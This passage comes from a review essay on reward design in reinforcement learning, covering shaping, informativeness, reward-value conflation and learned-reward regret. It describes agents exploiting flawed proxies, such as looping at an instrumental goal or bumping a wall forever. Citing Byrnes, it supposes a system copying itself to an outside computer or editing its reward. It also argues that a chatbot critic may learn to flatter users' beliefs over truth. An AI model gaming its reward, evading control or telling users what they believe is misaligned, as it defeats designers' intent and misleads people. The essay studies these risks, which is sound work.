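Here w(s) is how often the target policy visits the state, π is the learner's current policy, and A is the advantage of an action under the original reward when the target policy acts afterwards. Both means are over actions drawn from π. A reward scores highly if it gives larger values to actions that are better than the learner's average, in states the target policy visits often. Multiplying the reward by ten would multiply the score by ten, so the designer has to limit the reward's size.

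For an agent that tosses a coin at each step of the corridor, the dense reward scores about three times as high as the goal reward, if visits count equally whenever they occur. Maximising the score alone would therefore favour the dense reward, whose optimal policy never reaches the goal. Devidze and colleagues prevent this by separately requiring that no action have a higher advantage under the new reward than under the original one, assuming the target policy acts afterwards. Stepping away at distance 1 has an advantage of −0.19 under the goal reward and about +0.02 under the dense one, so the dense reward violates the constraint.

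Devidze and colleagues tested the method in two small navigation tasks, with a teacher that knew an optimal policy and kept adjusting the reward as the learner changed. Learners improved much faster than with the original reward, and faster than with a designed reward that ignored their current policy. The advantage of adapting the reward was greatest when the learners started with different bad habits. They caution that changing the reward during training could make learning unstable.

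The main weakness of choosing a reward by its results is that they hold only for one learner. The dense reward is the best choice for an agent that looks two steps ahead but a very bad one for an agent that looks three. In Fish-or-Bait, an agent given the reward that was best for a 25,000-step run kept eating worms when it ran for longer. Experts who design rewards by trial and error often produce ones that transfer poorly to other algorithms. Sorg's later method reduces this problem by adjusting the reward while the agent runs, but it has to keep measuring performance by the designer's reward, so someone still has to write a faithful specification.

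### Keeping the specification separate from the help

Since the designer needs a faithful reward anyway, one option is to leave it alone and help the learner in other ways. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers designers who have a goal in mind for a separate learning agent. A reward expresses the designer's preferences if the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when the first policy's expected total reward is higher from some point on. This definition does not refer to how the agent learns, so the designer has no reason to revise the specification when the learner improves.

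Potentials, normalisation, better exploration and better critics can each help the learner. For the same reason, some researchers argue for improving critics for language models instead of adding process rewards.

In the corridor, this approach keeps the benefits of the dense reward without its flaw. The designer can express the idea behind the dense reward, that being closer to the goal is better, as a potential of −0.3 times the distance, which is 0 at the goal, as required. At distance 1, the agent gets 1.3 for entering the goal and −0.24 for stepping away. Coming back from distance 2 earns 0.33, but the discounted shaping rewards for the round trip total only 0.057, which is less than the agent loses by delaying the goal. The planning agent now reaches the goal in four steps however far it looks ahead. The informativeness score is about four times that of the goal reward, and the reward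 satisfies Devidze and colleagues' constraint because shaping leaves every advantage unchanged.

The designer therefore did not need to choose between a faithful sparse reward and an unfaithful dense one in this case. The designer would have to choose if no good potential function were available, which can happen in several ways.

The most obvious obstacle to using a potential is a lack of knowledge, as in a maze without a map. Devidze (2024) adds in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that potentials tend to assign a different number to every state and action, which makes the reward hard for people to read and check. Rewards for subgoals, or for success alone, are easier to understand. A designer who wants people to be able to check the reward therefore has a reason to hesitate before using even a correct potential.

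A potential may also be unable to provide the help a limited agent needs. Sorg shows this for an agent that plans H steps ahead. The shaping terms telescope, so they add γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) to the value of each plan, where s₀ is the present state and s_H is the plan's final state. The present state is the same for every plan, so shaping has the same effect as placing a value on the final state. Two plans that reach the same final state by different routes get the same adjustment. If the agent misjudges something along the way, a potential can't correct the error, but a more general reward can. Sorg reports that general rewards outperformed potentials in several environments, including the board game Othello. However, general rewards aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

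Fish-or-Bait raises a harder problem. A potential keeps fishing optimal, which is what the designer wants from an agent with enough time. An agent with only 15,000 steps does better if it never tries to fish, because it would spend most of those steps learning how. The designer could reduce this conflict by including the deadline in the specification, but fishing would still be the best policy for an agent that already knew the task.

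If the designer has no useful potential, a step penalty may still help, but in a large environment the agent may never learn the task if the specification is left unchanged. The designer might then train the agent on an imperfect dense reward before switching to the faithful one, as in the cabinet task, although the right length for this warm-up is hard to predict.

### When a small error ruins the outcome

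The case for putting fidelity first is that a nearly faithful reward can still lead to large losses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the usual picture, in which the agent optimises a proxy because the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly. If small errors in the proxy caused only small losses, a designer could accept a few more of them to speed up learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state model to show that the losses can be severe.

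The common state has a reward of 0. From there, an agent that chooses "move" has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a means to something else. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which is what the human really wants and has a large reward M. The agent then always returns to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

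Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always moves takes 102 steps on average to complete a cycle, and its true reward is 99 per cycle, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer's proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, or 5, as a sign of progress. Going round the cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

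The proxy doesn't need to be as generous as 5. Anything above 0.99, or less than 1% of the reward for the terminal goal, has the same result. Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as conflating reward with value. Apart from scale and an added constant, their proxy is

(1 − β) × true reward + β × optimal value

The optimal value of the instrumental goal is high because the terminal goal is only one step away. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the worst outcome follows if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

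Two features of the environment make it this sensitive. The agent can visit the most rewarding state only rarely, and it can stay as long as it likes in a valuable but unrewarding state. If ε were 1, a cycle would take three steps and earn 35 per step under the proxy, so the same bonus of 5 would do no harm. The corridor has both features, since entering the goal ends the episode but the agent can return to distance 1 as often as it likes.

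Marklund and colleagues name reward shaping as a common source of the problem, because designers often try to speed up learning by rewarding the means to a goal. The effect depends on the form of the shaping. If designers use the optimal value function as a reward, the agent earns reward at every step for being in a promising position. If they use it as a potential, the agent earns reward only when the potential changes, so it gains no lasting benefit from staying put.

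Learned rewards can go wrong in this way without anyone intending to shape them. Suppose people compare two possible next steps from the same state and judge them partly by what they expect to happen afterwards. The standard method assumes they consider only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In their example from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They note that their theorem on slight conflation applies only to the three-state model, and that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

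In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) examine whether low error in a learned reward ensures low regret when an agent optimises it. A sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, regret can be high under some realistic data distributions.

The corridor shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right except that it pays 1 for bumping into the wall. If bumps make up one step in 1,000 of the test data, the average error is 0.001, yet an agent at the wall maximises the learned reward by bumping into it forever. To rule this out, the false reward for a bump would have to be below 0.073, for an average error below about 0.00007. But if bumps made up only one step in a million, the original mistake would give an average error of 0.000001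 and the same useless policy. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training discourages the policy from changing too much, as it usually does for language models.

An easily learned reward can make such errors more urgent. A far-sighted agent with the dense reward walks straight to distance 1 and starts going back and forth, while an agent that can't learn from the sparse reward just wanders. But a fault that appears early in training is also easier to notice. A worse possibility, based on the table at the start of the section, is that a designer tests the dense reward on an agent that looks two steps ahead, sees perfect behaviour, and finds the failure only after someone improves the agent. This is a strong reason not to rely on a learner's limits to make a reward safe.

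Even so, fidelity is not enough, as the accurate but flat reward models showed. A sparse reward can also be unfaithful, because a reward given only for reaching the goal leaves out everything else the designer cares about, such as whether the agent breaks things on the way.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats an imperfect written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. The agent infers what the true objective might be and avoids risks when it enters a new environment, which reduced harmful side effects in the paper's experiments. An agent in the corridor could likewise infer that the designer wanted it to enter the goal, if it knew that the designer had written the dense reward for a short-sighted learner. This would make imperfect hints less dangerous, but the agent would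 need a good model of how people design rewards.

### What a critic might come to value

The arguments so far assume that the agent pursues the reward. Two forum essays on AI alignment argue that a trained system may instead pursue whatever its critic has learned to value. If so, even a designer who cares only about fidelity has to consider how the critic learns. Neither essay reports experiments, and their main conclusions lack direct experimental support.

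In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes argues that an actor–critic agent judges complex plans by its learned value function, because the reward arrives only after the agent has acted. Training makes the value function a better approximation of future reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. The reward then corrects the value function, but this is too late if the plan was to copy the system to an outside computer or to edit the reward itself. Byrnes gives the human example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned values are against it, even though taking it would be rewarding.

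Byrnes sees a danger in training the critic either too much or too little. If training continues long enough, the critic may learn the reward's errors as well as its intended content, and the agent will exploit them. If the designer stops updating the critic early, the critic's values may depend on what it happened to experience first, and may not extend sensibly to new situations. He offers no general way to find the right amount of training.

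The other essay, *What Values May an AI Learn?* by Towards_Keeperhood, considers what a critic would learn from human feedback on a chatbot. The chatbot already has a model of the world, including the user's beliefs, while the critic starts from scratch. If two functions predict reward equally well, the critic is more likely to learn the one that is simpler for a neural network. It might learn to value text that matches what the system believes, which would be a form of honesty, or text that matches what the user believes. The second function is about equally simple and predicts reward better, because people sometimes reward false statements they believe and penalise true ones they don't. Towards_Keeperhood concludes that the critic would probably learn the second.

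Some evidence supports parts of this reasoning. Neural networks tend to learn smooth value functions before jagged ones, and critics for language models often miss sharp changes within an answer. But "simple for a network" is hard to define for something like honesty, and these results don't show which human concepts would be simple for a critic to learn. In the comments on the essay, one reader argues that the critic will get many of its concepts from the world model, but that a single number per episode provides little information for learning rich ones. Another replies that these numbers can provide a lot of information over a whole training run, especially if a capable system assigns them using detailed criteria.

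The argument applies most directly to agents that consult a value function whenever they plan. Towards_Keeperhood notes that current language models don't have a separate critic of this kind and start out by imitating human reasoning. Even PPO uses its critic only during training.

For those agents, two rewards in the corridor can lead critics to rank the four squares in opposite orders, even though both rewards make the agent walk straight to the goal. Suppose the designer lowers the dense bonus to 0.25, which makes the reward correct. The optimal values at distances 1 to 4 are then 1.25, 1.38, 1.49 and 1.59. They rise with distance from the goal because an agent further away has more bonuses still to collect. Under the goal reward, they fall from 1 to 0.729.

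With the potential of −0.3 times the distance, the values are 1.3, 1.5, 1.71 and 1.93, which also rise with distance. This normally does no harm, because moving away from the goal brings a negative shaping reward that cancels the difference. An agent that compared imagined situations by the critic's state values alone would ignore that reward and prefer the far end. The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers policies that maximise the return, not agents that use the critic in this way.

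These are exact values, and a trained network might learn something else. An experimenter could test this by training planning agents with each reward and then opening a door that lets them move to any square. Agents that value being near the goal would choose distance 1, while agents that rely on the state values from either shaped reward would choose distance 4.
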